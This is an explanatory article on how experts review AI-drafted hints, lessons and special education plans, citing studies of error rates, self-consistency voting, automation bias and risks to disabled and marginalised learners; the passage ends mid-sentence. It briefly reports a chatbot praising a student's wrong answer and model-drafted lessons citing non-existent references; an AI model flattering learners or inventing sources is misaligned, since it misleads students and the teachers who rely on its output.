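# Expert review of AI-drafted teaching materials for vulnerable learners

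## What the model drafts, who checks it and which learners are at stake

In expert review of AI-drafted teaching materials, a qualified person reads what a language model has written for students and then approves, edits or rejects it. Teachers, universities and tutoring companies use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write hints, explanations, lessons and special education planning documents. Schools are short of the time needed to read all of this material, but if nobody reads it, students are left to find the mistakes themselves.

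Suppose a thirteen-year-old with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects work with numbers, is stuck on the equation 3(x + 4) = 21. A model drafts this hint: "Multiply out the bracket to get 3x + 4 = 21, then take 4 from both sides." Multiplying out is a sound plan, but the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well, which gives 3x + 12 = 21 and x = 3. A student who follows the hint gets 17/3 and is shown a very common mistake as if it were the correct method. A maths teacher would correct the hint in seconds, but the student probably couldn't, because this is the step they asked for help with.

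Real drafts can be wrong by a single character. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial of maths tutoring by chat in which a model's draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The supervising tutor changed the 2 to a 3 and sent the message.

### The materials, and when a person can read them

A hint is a short piece of help for a student who is stuck on a problem or has answered it wrongly. It can be a line of text or a question about a smaller part of the problem. A worked solution gives the full answer step by step. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compares worked solutions from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors. A lesson is longer and includes explanation, examples and exercises for a whole class.

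An Individualized Education Program (IEP) is the legally required plan for a US student who receives special education, and it sets out the student's goals and the services the school will provide. Drafting IEPs with AI is already common. Education Week (2025) reported that 57% of the 275 special education teachers surveyed had used AI in the 2024–25 school year to help with IEPs or with the accommodation plans that another disability law requires, up from 39% a year earlier.

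How much a person can check depends heavily on when the model writes. A reviewer can read, correct and store material generated in advance, and one review serves every student who later sees it. Live material responds to something a student has just typed. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied live feedback at the University of Munich, where 70 students sat a mock statistics exam online and GPT-4 commented on each answer when they asked for feedback. It wrote 2,389 comments, and no teacher read them before the students did. A person can check a live model's replies before a student sees them, as the tutor did in the highest common factor example, but each conversation then takes some of the tutor's attention for as long as it lasts.

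### Four arrangements for review

When a qualified person reviews every item first, students see only material that person has approved. Pardos and Bhandari worked this way. One of them checked each ChatGPT hint for a correct answer, correct working and appropriate language. If a hint failed any of these checks, they removed the problem from the experiment.

Under sampled review, the expert reads some items to estimate the quality of the rest. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen hints and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read). In a bank of 5,000 hints, that would mean about 150 faulty ones, and the reviewer would not know which they were.

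In a third arrangement, a program or second model screens everything first and escalates doubtful items to a person. The weakness is that no person sees the items it wrongly approves. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who review research on AI in education at Stanford, had the same problem when they used a model to screen 185 research papers. It sent 81 to human readers, and the team warns that it may have dropped a relevant study before any human saw it.

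Finally, an expert can audit the material after delivery, as Herklotz and colleagues did. One of them, who grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything that might mislead a first-semester student. A colleague then checked the flagged comments. About 7% of all comments, roughly 170, contained errors, and the students had already read them. That figure may be too low because the colleague didn't check for errors the first reader had missed, although the deliberately broad definition of an error raises it.

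A little arithmetic connects these arrangements. Let e be the share of drafts that are faulty, s the share that a person reads before release, and d the detection rate, the share of real errors that the reader catches. If the reader repairs everything caught and chooses items at random, the residual error rate, the share of items still faulty after review, is

e × (1 − s × d).

If 7% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who reads every draft and catches half of the faulty ones leaves 3.5% faulty. A reviewer who reads a random tenth and catches every faulty draft in it leaves 6.3%. Sampling can therefore estimate a batch's error rate but removes few of the errors, unless a bad sample leads someone to withdraw or reread the whole batch. An automated check improves on random sampling to the extent that it directs the reviewer to faulty drafts.

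### What counts as an error, and who can see it

The hint about the bracket contains a factual error, meaning a wrong answer, step or statement. A pedagogical error is material that is true but teaches badly. "The answer is x = 3" would be one, since it leaves the student nothing to do. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, lists others, such as a bot that gives a full explanation without asking what the student has tried, or one that explains division through limits to a student who has never seen a fraction. Some failures are both. If a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the bot replies with praise, the reply is false and also misses a chance to correct the student's mistake.

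A reviewer therefore has to judge more than correctness. Human raters following the guidelines in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) also judge whether a reply points to the student's mistake, addresses the misconception behind it, withholds the final answer and avoids inventing errors in correct work. The three-point check that Pardos and Bhandari used has no questions of this kind, and it would pass a correct explanation that was far too advanced for the student.

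Checking only final answers is weaker still. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), the best of five models gave the right final answer 97.3% of the time, but only 56.6% of the tutoring dialogues across all five were correct throughout. The first figure comes from single prompts and the second from conversations with a human tester. The models are also long out of date, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Even so, the gap shows why a reviewer has to read the working.

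*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that experiments on how far people rely on AI usually score them against a correct answer. Much of what teachers produce has no such answer. Two good teachers can disagree, for instance, about whether a lesson needs another example. It is hard to give a detection rate for errors when competent people disagree about what counts as one.

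Different faults also need different reviewers. Someone with subject expertise sees that 3x + 4 is wrong. Someone with teaching expertise notices when a hint gives too much away or addresses a misunderstanding the student does not have. Someone with disability expertise recognises that a hint with four operations in one sentence may be too much for a student with weak working memory, or that a blind student's screen reader may be unable to read an equation presented as an image. One person rarely has all three kinds of expertise. Special educators often teach across several subjects and grade levels, according to NPR's *Special ed diaries* (2026), so the adult who best understands a student's disability may miss a subtle algebra error. The undergraduates who rated hints for Pardos and Bhandari came from a maths tutoring project, so they were suited to checking algebra, but their background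 gives little indication of whether they would notice a problem for a dyslexic reader.

### Vulnerable learners

Here, a vulnerable learner is a student with a disability or from a historically marginalised group, for whom faulty material is more likely or more harmful. A disability can change what good material looks like, in its format, length or pace, and US law gives many disabled students a plan that sets out such changes. Marginalisation by race, language or poverty describes how institutions have treated a group. A Black student or a student from a poor family does not necessarily need a different algebra hint, and a model that supplies one may be doing harm. The risk for these students comes more from their circumstances, including tools that work less well in their language and schools with fewer staff. Disability and marginalisation also overlap. Michigan Public (2026) reported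 that special education staff turn over faster in schools that mainly serve low-income students.

These students may find errors harder to spot. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a statistics chatbot and gave learners a textbook, web search and a button for reporting problems. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, despite a small bonus for doing so. Learners who met the errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. Non-native English speakers reported fewer errors, and learners who knew less of the subject lost more marks. The 177 participants were college students and other adults, and the reported differences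 do not concern disability. Applying the result to a child with dyscalculia is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for any student who starts out behind.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by contrast, learners whose maths feedback was always wrong still improved more than learners who got no feedback, although they took longer and were more confused. That study measured improvement between two tests, whereas Li and colleagues measured performance on the practice problems themselves. The constant errors may have pushed learners to work things out. In this study too, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback.

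Many vulnerable learners also have fewer people to ask for help. NPR reports special educator shortages in 45 of the 50 states, while more than 8.2 million students, about one in six in public schools, receive special education. Mason-Williams, Bettini and colleagues (2025) found in *States face different special education staffing challenges that require targeted responses* that turnover among special educators rose sharply after the pandemic. A student who has no tutor at home to ask about a confusing hint may conclude that maths itself makes no sense.

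Some errors also have longer effects than others. A bad hint is gone when the student closes the page, but a wrong sentence in an IEP can shape the services a child gets for months. Government Technology notes that an IEP is a legally binding document with sensitive details of a student's health and history. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) reported on a sample of ten vendors of teaching materials with AI features. Only one offered outside evidence that those features improved results for students in general, let alone for disabled students. There is also reason to expect problems because, according to Education Week, the text that models learn from represents the lives of disabled people poorly.

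### The cost of review, and its weakness

The argument against more checking is that review delays help, and sometimes prevents it. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 40 hours to read the Munich comments before release, for one mock exam. Herklotz and colleagues say that the alternative in such a large course is no individual feedback. Writing the hints by hand is slower, taking 11 to 25 minutes per problem by the estimates that Pardos and Bhandari cite, and up to a year of full-time work for a textbook. In their experiment, learners with ChatGPT's help did better than learners with none, so withholding it would have left them worse off. The same holds in special education, where Kozleski, in work for Getting Down to Facts, a Stanford research project, describes AI tools that can help schools serve disabled students when specialists are scarce. Students who are hurt most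 by errors often have the least other support while they wait for review.

A reviewer can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this bias to people overlooking cues that something is wrong or assuming that the system knows better than they do. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments in which operators with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than operators with no aid. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions almost every time. People can also stop trusting a system after a few minor errors, and a reviewer who does so discards good hints.

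Reviewers may check teaching materials less carefully as the drafts improve, because someone who has approved several hundred sound drafts in a row is less likely to notice the next faulty one. A high approval rate, the share of drafts that reviewers pass unchanged or nearly so, can therefore reflect either good drafts or inattentive review. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye in which 193 teachers either received an AI assistant or carried on as usual. Those with the assistant used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students' motivation and confidence fell, and exam scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The trial does not establish that light revision was the cause.

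### What the causal studies cover

That trial is one of the few studies that can separate cause from coincidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) reviewed 818 papers on AI in education and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of those 20 that studied student tools took place in a US school. By the November 2026 update (Walker and colleagues), the total had reached 52, with 42 on tools for students and 12 on tools for educators (two cover both). Five of the new student studies come from US schools.

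Hardly any of this work tests review itself. The closest is a 2021 experiment, before ChatGPT, with about 19,000 public school students in Brazil. Some received automated feedback on their essays, some received it along with human graders' judgement, and a control group received neither. The automated feedback raised essay scores. Adding graders produced no measurable further gain, though students thought the feedback was better with graders involved. But the graders gave their own feedback rather than checking a language model's output for mistakes. The result concerns the effect of human attention on average scores and doesn't show how often a reviewer would have kept an error from reaching a student.

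The November update offers "little new evidence" on inequality, and the results of individual trials conflict. An adaptive Python course in Taiwan helped beginners and students at lower-tier schools most. Gemini-guided maths lessons in Sierra Leone did more for students who were already strong, and a chatbot for programming students in Germany and the Netherlands widened the gap for those who knew little at the start. As for disability, Fesler and colleagues wrote in March that the research did not examine effects on students with IEPs or 504 plans. Walker and colleagues list the samples for the 32 studies added since, and none is described as a group of students with disabilities.

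## Mathematics hints in OATutor, and why harder problems need more checking

Unlike the Brazilian essay trial, Pardos and Bhandari's experiment measured both how many drafts were wrong and what people learned from the others. They used OATutor (Open Adaptive Tutor), an open-source tutoring system that takes its questions from openly licensed textbooks and offers students hints. The experiment ran from February to May 2023 and used ChatGPT 3.5. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the error rates are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because many later studies report only errors or only learning.

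### The 2023 experiment

The researchers recruited adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly gave each person ChatGPT's worked solutions, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. They also randomly assigned each person to elementary algebra, intermediate algebra, college algebra or statistics. Participants answered three test questions, practised on five more with any help they had been assigned, and then retook the same test. People without hints still found out whether each answer was right and could reveal the final answer to move on. Of the 394 people recruited, 274 finished and were included in the analysis. Their median age was between 36 and 40.

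The researchers gave ChatGPT no special instructions. They pasted in the text of each question and kept the reply, typically a worked solution of about 350 words. They left out questions with pictures because the model could read only text.

Six undergraduates checked the replies to 75 questions for correct answers, correct working and appropriate language. On average they failed 24 replies, or 32%. (The paper's counts by subject add up to 23 of 74, which makes little difference.) Every failed reply had both a wrong answer and wrong working, and none of the replies contained inappropriate language. The raters agreed almost perfectly, as they should when answers are clearly right or wrong. Each check took 38 seconds on average, so one person could check a bank of 5,000 hints in about 52 hours. Writing them by hand would take more than 900 hours, even at the lower estimate of 11 minutes each.

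### What the participants saw

Bhandari had already removed the questions whose hints failed prior review, so no participant saw a failed hint. The undergraduates' ratings served only to estimate the error rate. The learning results therefore describe only hints that had passed review and don't show how people would have done with the third that were faulty.

Removing the question is also an easier remedy than most teachers have, because a teacher who finds a wrong hint usually still needs a hint for that question. In intermediate algebra, only 8 of the 15 questions remained, exactly the number the experiment required, and the researchers had planned to switch topics if fewer did. The experiment therefore compared ChatGPT with human tutors only on questions that ChatGPT could answer.

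The table gives failure rates and learning gains. A gain is the rise in average test score, in percentage points. The self-consistency column shows how often the answer chosen by this automated check was still wrong.

| Subject | Failed the check | Wrong after self-consistency | Gain with ChatGPT | Gain with human tutors' hints | Gain with no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 6 of 24 (25%) | 0% | 29.5 | 20.5 | 22.7 |
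| Intermediate algebra | 7 of 15 (47%) | 2% | 9.5 | 5.8 | −4.0 |
| College algebra | 3 of 11 (27%) | 2% | 9.5 | 6.3 | −7.4 |
| Statistics | 7 of 24 (29%) | 13% | 18.8 | 11.1 | −7.6 |

Across the four subjects, scores rose by 17.0 points with ChatGPT's help, 11.6 with the tutors' hints and 1.9 with no hints. ChatGPT's advantage was statistically significant over no hints but not over the tutors' hints (p = 0.42, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap this large). The paper's title calls the gains equivalent, which claims too much, because a study of this size can miss a real difference in either direction. The ChatGPT group also started lower than the tutors' group (43.5% against 53.5%), so it had more room to improve, and it still finished lower (60.5% against 65.1%). Within each subject, the starting scores did not differ significantly. In an earlier pilot by the same researchers,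 with 77 people, the human hints did better, though many participants had scored near the top before they began. The main experiment gives no sign that reviewed ChatGPT help taught less than the tutors' help, but the size of any difference remains uncertain.

### Asking the same question ten times

Thirty-eight seconds per hint is manageable for a textbook, but a live tutor often can't wait that long. Pardos and Bhandari therefore tested self-consistency, which needs no answer key or second model. They asked ChatGPT each question ten times and kept the most common final answer, choosing at random if two answers tied.

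Take the equation 3(x + 4) = 21 again. Suppose seven of the ten responses give x = 3, two give 17/3 because they forget to multiply the 4, and one gives 5 after a subtraction error. The method selects the most common answer, x = 3, so the student sees a correct solution. A single response would have had a three in ten chance of being wrong. The method works here because the wrong answers differ from each other as well as from the right one.

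Choosing the most common of ten answers fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the question asks for the probability that at least one of them happens. The right answer is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. The 0.2 is the probability that both happen, which is subtracted because adding 0.5 and 0.4 counts it twice. A model that treats the events as mutually exclusive (unable to happen together) leaves out the subtraction and gets 0.9. If six of the ten responses make this mistake and the other four are correct, the method picks 0.9 and discards the correct solutions. Generating a hundred responses instead of ten would make it more likely to pick the wrong answer.

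A short calculation shows where the method turns from help to harm. Let p be the chance that one response is right, and take the worst case, in which all wrong responses give the same answer. If the ten responses are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of ten. The right answer wins with probability

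P(6) + P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(10) + ½ × P(5).

With p = 0.7 this comes to about 90%, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. With p = 0.4 it comes to about 27%, so voting raises the error rate from 60% to 73%. When the wrong answers differ from one another, voting does better than this in both cases.

In the experiment, self-consistency reduced the error rate to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra subjects, but 13% of the chosen answers in statistics were still wrong. The statistics questions covered independent and mutually exclusive events, where a shared misconception like the one above is plausible, though 13% is only three of the 24 questions.

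The algebra result also comes from only 50 questions, drawn from one topic in each of the three algebra subjects. Even if none of the 50 had failed, the true error rate could have been as high as about 6%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of items read). The 2% figures must be averages over the six raters, because one failure among the 11 college algebra questions would already be 9%.

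Self-consistency could also help a school decide which hints a person should read. A close vote, such as five to four, suggests that the answer is less reliable, and a program could send that question to an expert. But the program would pass a wrong answer that won ten to nil, so it would miss the errors the model makes most consistently. The vote also compares only final answers, so it would not detect worked solutions that give too much away.

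Pardos and Bhandari described algebra as "primed for completely autonomous educational content generation," but they were more careful about other subjects. Where errors can't be brought close to zero, they suggested presenting the model as an "imperfect robot" so that students read its answers critically. This leaves students to check the answers, which Li and colleagues found learners did poorly, especially those who knew less about the subject. The label therefore offers little protection to a child who is already behind, though it may be fair to a confident adult.

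### PromptHive, where experts write the instructions

An expert can also step in before the model writes anything. *PromptHive* (Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for writing prompts, the instructions given to a model. Pardos and Bhandari both worked on the project. The expert writes a prompt for hints, tries it on random problems from the textbook, reads the resulting hints and revises the prompt. Good prompts go into a shared library, where colleagues can copy and adapt them. A prompt can cover a whole textbook or a single lesson.

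Ten experts tried it, all students or recent graduates aged 18 to 24 who had each written material for at least 75 OATutor problems by hand. In 90-minute sessions, they produced prompts for all 59 lessons of a college algebra textbook. They rated the mental workload at 27 on a 100-point scale, compared with 55 for writing hints by hand. Reza and colleagues estimate that the work took a thirtieth of the time, hours instead of months. The experts were rarely satisfied with one general prompt for the whole book, and adapted it for 51 of the 59 lessons.

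This arrangement resembles sampled review, since the expert reads hints for a few problems and assumes the prompt will work as well on the rest. But the experts used their samples to improve the prompts, not to estimate how many hints were wrong. A good prompt makes the style of the hints more consistent, as several of the experts noticed, but it can't guarantee that the arithmetic is right in a hint nobody has read.

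For the learning study, Reza and colleagues recruited 358 college students online and analysed the 225 who finished at least one lesson. Average scores rose by 8.1 points with PromptHive's hints and 7.5 points with the older handwritten ones, a difference well within chance. The gap was much wider in some lessons. In one, students gained 21.5 points with PromptHive's hints and 10.3 with the handwritten ones, and in another they gained 10.1 and 21.4. Each group had about 30 students or fewer, so much of this variation may be noise, but an overall average could still hide a lesson with poor hints.

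These students had less protection from errors than the participants in the 2023 experiment. A hint in several steps has no single final answer to vote on, so the researchers instead generated 30 versions of each hint, turned each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the version closest to the average. This finds the most typical wording, but two hints that differ by one digit have almost the same wording, so the method is probably weak at removing the kind of mistake that matters in algebra.

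Two of the researchers then spent about nine and a half hours on the 80 questions. That is about seven minutes a question, more than ten times as long as the check for correctness took in 2023. They report checking whether the hints displayed properly and followed the system's format, but not whether the mathematics was right. They may have corrected errors they happened to notice, but the equal gains can't be credited to prior review for accuracy.

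One of the ten experts, who taught seventh-grade maths, wrote a prompt with vulnerable learners in mind. In the first version, the expert requested hints for English learners with ADHD and severe learning disabilities, with at most ten words per step. The expert then adjusted the prompt by eye, and by the final version had removed the word limit and the mentions of English learners and ADHD. The final version requested enthusiastic, easy hints for "special education students", with emojis. The word limit was the one instruction that a reviewer could easily have checked, and it might have helped a student who loses track of long sentences. Nobody tested these hints with disabled students, and the textbook was for college.

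### More errors, and more hints to read

Another expert thought that complex problems would benefit from closer oversight. Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, measured how much worse hints become as problems get harder. They studied formal logic problems, in which a student applies named rules to given statements until they reach the conclusion. For example, the rule of simplification lets the student derive F from "I and F". A program can check every such step, so the researchers could count errors in all the hints without a person reading them.

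Researchers took 30 university students' homework on 18 problems and recorded each point a student had reached along the way. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a hint for the next step in each of the resulting 1,050 different situations. The checker rejected a hint if the step broke a rule of logic, repeated something the student had already done or relied on a line the student did not yet have. It accepted 75% of the hints. The pass rate fell from 87.9% at the first of five difficulty levels to 63.2% at the last, so the share of rejected hints tripled from 12% to 37%. The model did particularly badly on rules that involve negation, which people also find hard.

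The share of hints a reviewer must read follows from the formula for the residual error rate, e × (1 − s × d). If a school accepts 5% faulty hints and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the hints they read, the reviewer must read about 65% of the hints at the first level and 96% at the last. If the reviewer catches only 85% of the errors at the last level, 5.5% of the hints will still be faulty even after the reviewer has read them all. Errors are also likely to be harder to catch in harder problems, because the reviewer has to solve the problem too, and each check will take longer than 38 seconds.

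Harder problems also tend to have more routes to a solution, so they need more hints. OATutor shows every student the same help for a given question, so each hint needs only one check. In the logic tutor, 18 problems led to 1,050 situations, about 58 per problem, and more students would have reached more situations. Even at the 2023 pace of 38 seconds per hint, checking one hint for each problem would take about 11 minutes, while checking one for each situation would take about 11 hours. Unless a program can do most of the checking, it becomes impractical for a person to review every hint in advance on the harder problems, where a model's errors are most common. Such a program exists for logic, but usually not for a word problem about train times, because someone has to decide whether the equation matches the story.

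The level of a course is a poor predictor of errors. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT failed most often in intermediate algebra and did about as well in college algebra as in elementary algebra, although the numbers were small. After self-consistency was applied, statistics had the highest error rate. In the logic study, long statements and negation predicted mistakes. A school deciding where to assign reviewers should therefore have them check a sample from each topic rather than assume that the early chapters are safe.

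These figures also describe older technology. Tithi and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because they considered them too costly for classroom use at the time. Such models are now common and make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Hints at every level would be much more accurate today, and accuracy may fall less as problems get harder. The decline in teaching quality on harder problems may take longer to disappear. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compared a basic AI tutor with one designed to address students' misconceptions. The second tutor gave better feedback on most measures, and its lead was larger on later assignments with harder concepts. On those assignments, it also gave students less to act on, because it avoided telling them what to do.

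### How accurate the tools of 2026 are

Evidence on the accuracy of 2026 tools in ordinary school and college mathematics is patchy, and some of it concerns small models. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) tested a lightweight model adapted to one large university mathematics course. Annotators judged 75.3% of its answers fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. The strongest models can do much better, but schools often choose small models for their price or privacy. Hints from small models need more checking than hints from large ones, so a school can't use a claim about "AI in 2026" to decide how much to trust the particular product it has bought.

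*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 13 AI tutors, using a range of models, against human experts in preparing students for the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools whose quantitative section mostly covers school mathematics. The AI tutors planned the lesson, wrote practice problems with answer keys and taught by text chat for an hour, and no expert reviewed their messages first. The human tutors taught by video call. Across 2,383 participants and both the quantitative and verbal sections, students taught by AI gained 0.6 percentage points less than those taught by humans. The researchers had set a margin of about 4 points in advance and showed that the true difference probably lay within it, a proper test of equivalence that the 2023 experiment lacked. Equivalence also held for the quantitative section alone.

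StudentBench gives only a loose indication of how many errors the students met. They could press a button to dispute the answer to a practice problem, and they disputed about 11% of the quantitative answers with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model and the worst tutor on this measure. Some of those disputes were surely the students' own mistakes, but students also had no reason to dispute errors they didn't notice. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 23 and preparing for a graduate entrance exam, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below chance. The result is strong evidence that unreviewed maths tutoring can work for capable young adults, but little evidence of how it would work for a thirteen-year-old with dyscalculia.

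A British study published on 1 December 2026 was less favourable. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and "largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one of the tools struggled to give students high-quality feedback, and that the researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking". If the answers were mostly right but the teaching was weaker, a reviewer who checked only the answers would have found little to correct.

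The finding matters for vulnerable learners because the British government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reported that tutors feared the tools would lack human oversight and wanted the education department to consult them first.

A separate study at the University of Cambridge suggests what a human tutor may add. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (2026) carried a report on it by the news agency Xinhua, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*. The researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to three groups. One group used an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, one had one-to-one help from a teacher, and one used a web search engine with its AI features switched off. All worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, and both the AI and the teachers gave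 hints without giving away answers.

The analysis covered 149 students' answers. Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Those with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher, but 19.2% felt stressed afterwards, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. The lead researcher thought teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their help. The study covered only one college and 40 minutes of work, so it can't settle the matter, but its explanation concerns responsiveness to students rather than mathematical errors.

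Results also differ between groups of students. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, described two studies that shared a researcher. In one, a little AI-supported maths practice seemed as if it might help struggling middle school students. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

### From checking answers to checking teaching

In the logic study, the model's explanations were weaker at giving the reason for a step than at getting the step right. Two experts rated a fifth of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 3.9 for following the rules and fitting the student's current position, 3.1 for clarity, 2.2 for explaining why the step was worth taking, and 1.7 for showing how it fitted into the larger plan. A student who reads such a hint learns what to do next but may be stuck again one step later. Similarly, three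 quarters of the university course model's answers were fully correct, but only 44.7% fully matched what the student had wanted, such as an explanation, a check of their own work or a hint.

Human tutors' corrections follow much the same pattern. In the British chat trial with the highest common factor error, 44.3% of the tutors' edits dealt with the pace of the conversation and 19.5% softened the tone, according to Eedi, the company that ran the trial with Google DeepMind. In *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review of research on hints, Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the open question is moving from whether models can write accurate hints to whether they can write hints with a sound teaching purpose.

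Having another model answer the teaching questions doesn't yet look safe. Tithi and colleagues also asked a model to grade the logic explanations using the experts' criteria. Its scores for clarity were close to the experts'. On whether a hint explained the larger plan, it gave an average of 2.5 where the experts gave 1.7, and its scores had almost no relation to theirs. Its scores were most inflated where the hints were weakest. Newer models may grade better, but a school would need to compare their grades with an expert's before relying on them.

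People also find some of these judgements hard. In the university course study, annotators agreed 92% of the time about correctness but only 62% of the time about relevance, partly because they differed over which details were useful and which were padding. The two logic experts agreed much more closely, even on the larger plan, after they had worked out precise criteria together. An expert who checks teaching therefore needs specific questions, such as "Does the hint say why this step helps?", which is easier to apply consistently than "Is this a good hint?"

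The answers still need checking. A hint that explains a wrong step clearly and kindly may do more damage than a clumsy one, since the student has more reason to believe it. The scoring in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* sensibly gives zero to any reply with a factual error and awards points for teaching only to correct replies. A school could similarly separate checking for correctness from reviewing the teaching. Programs can test the final answers in algebra and every step in formal logic, and on the maths platform ASSISTments a second pass by the model removed many faulty explanations. Where such checks have a measured and very low error rate, most of an expert's time is better spent on the teaching. In topics where the model makes consistent mistakes, or where no program can judge the working, a person still has to do the mathematics first.

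## Lesson drafts edited by teachers

A hint helps with one question, while a lesson plan involves dozens of decisions, such as what students should be able to do by the end, which example comes first and how long the practical work takes. Self-consistency is of little use for lesson plans because they have no single final answer to count across drafts.

Teachers who edit lesson drafts usually also teach the lessons, unlike the undergraduates who checked OATutor's hints. They know the class, and if they miss an error, they may notice it when the children look puzzled. But they are often the only reviewers, and they are probably using the model because they are short of time.

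### Splitting a lesson into parts

In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write lessons for novice maths tutors, not for pupils. The lessons covered how to encourage students to be independent, ask for help and turn on their cameras. Each had a title page with objectives, a tutoring scenario with questions, a section of instruction, another scenario and a conclusion with references. A lesson designer chose research articles for the model to draw on.

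The researchers generated each lesson in five ways, from one request for the whole lesson to a separate request for each part. In the three-request version, the model wrote the title page and opening scenario first, then the instruction section, then the rest, and each later request included the text written so far. Two experienced tutors scored the results against 17 yes-or-no criteria. Lessons from a single request met 10.67 criteria on average, those from three requests met 14.67 and those from five met 13.33. With only three lessons per method, the gap between three and five requests is four criteria in total, which is weak evidence about the best number of parts.

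On the individual criteria, all fifteen lessons had properly structured scenarios and used examples in the instruction section, but only one had authentic references, even though the researchers had supplied real papers. A draft that looks complete and follows the format can still cite articles that don't exist, so a reviewer has to look up the references.

Two lesson designers then compared the three-request lessons with lessons they had written themselves. They particularly liked the scenarios, because it takes a long time to write two that are equally difficult but feel different. They also thought the model saved time on multiple-choice questions, and one praised its charts of good and bad things for a tutor to say.

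The reviewers found more to fix in the explanations. The feedback on multiple-choice questions mostly explained the right answer and neglected the wrong ones. This is a serious gap for a learner who is behind, because a well-chosen wrong option reflects a particular misunderstanding. The drafts also mixed up "learners", "tutors" and "students", so a trainee could lose track of who should do what. The instruction sections were long and disjointed, and one mentioned a teaching framework without explaining it. One designer thought some of the lessons could be used "after a few rounds of modification", and added that her own lessons also went through several rounds.

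Neither designer saw biased or offensive content, but two people reading three lessons can't establish the "ethical reliability" that Lin and colleagues count among their findings. An inoffensive lesson can also be useless to a student who can't hear the video.

### Fifteen minutes against sixty

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes HypoCompass, a system for teaching university students to find faults in programs. The student plays a teaching assistant and helps simulated classmates whose code doesn't work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the practice material in sets of nine faulty programs, with an explanation and a correction for each, and 13 hints. About 90% of the material passed inspection, and labelling and editing a set took 15 minutes. Human teaching assistants needed about 60 minutes to write a set, and everything they wrote passed.

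One of the researchers also spent 11 minutes inspecting the teaching assistants' work, although there was nothing to correct. Most of the 15 minutes spent on the model's drafts was therefore probably reading time. Better models reduce the time spent on repairs, but a reviewer who reads everything still needs that reading time, so further improvement may save little time.

A school shouldn't expect the same ratio for lesson plans, because the researcher who did most of the inspection had helped to write the criteria, and a program tested the faulty code automatically. The timings also leave out the time an instructor would need to learn the system. Nineteen students improved by about 12% after using it, but the study had no comparison group.

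One part of the method does apply to lesson plans. The researchers checked the model's work at each step before it began the next, so that an early mistake wouldn't spread. A badly chosen objective affects the activities, the worksheet and the quiz, so a teacher who approves the objective first may avoid editing all of them later.

### Time saved in two English trials

The best evidence on ordinary teachers comes from two randomised trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, and run by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools. For ten weeks in 2024, half the schools used ChatGPT with an online guide and the other half avoided generative AI. In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week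 preparing these lessons, 31% less than the other group's 81.5 minutes.

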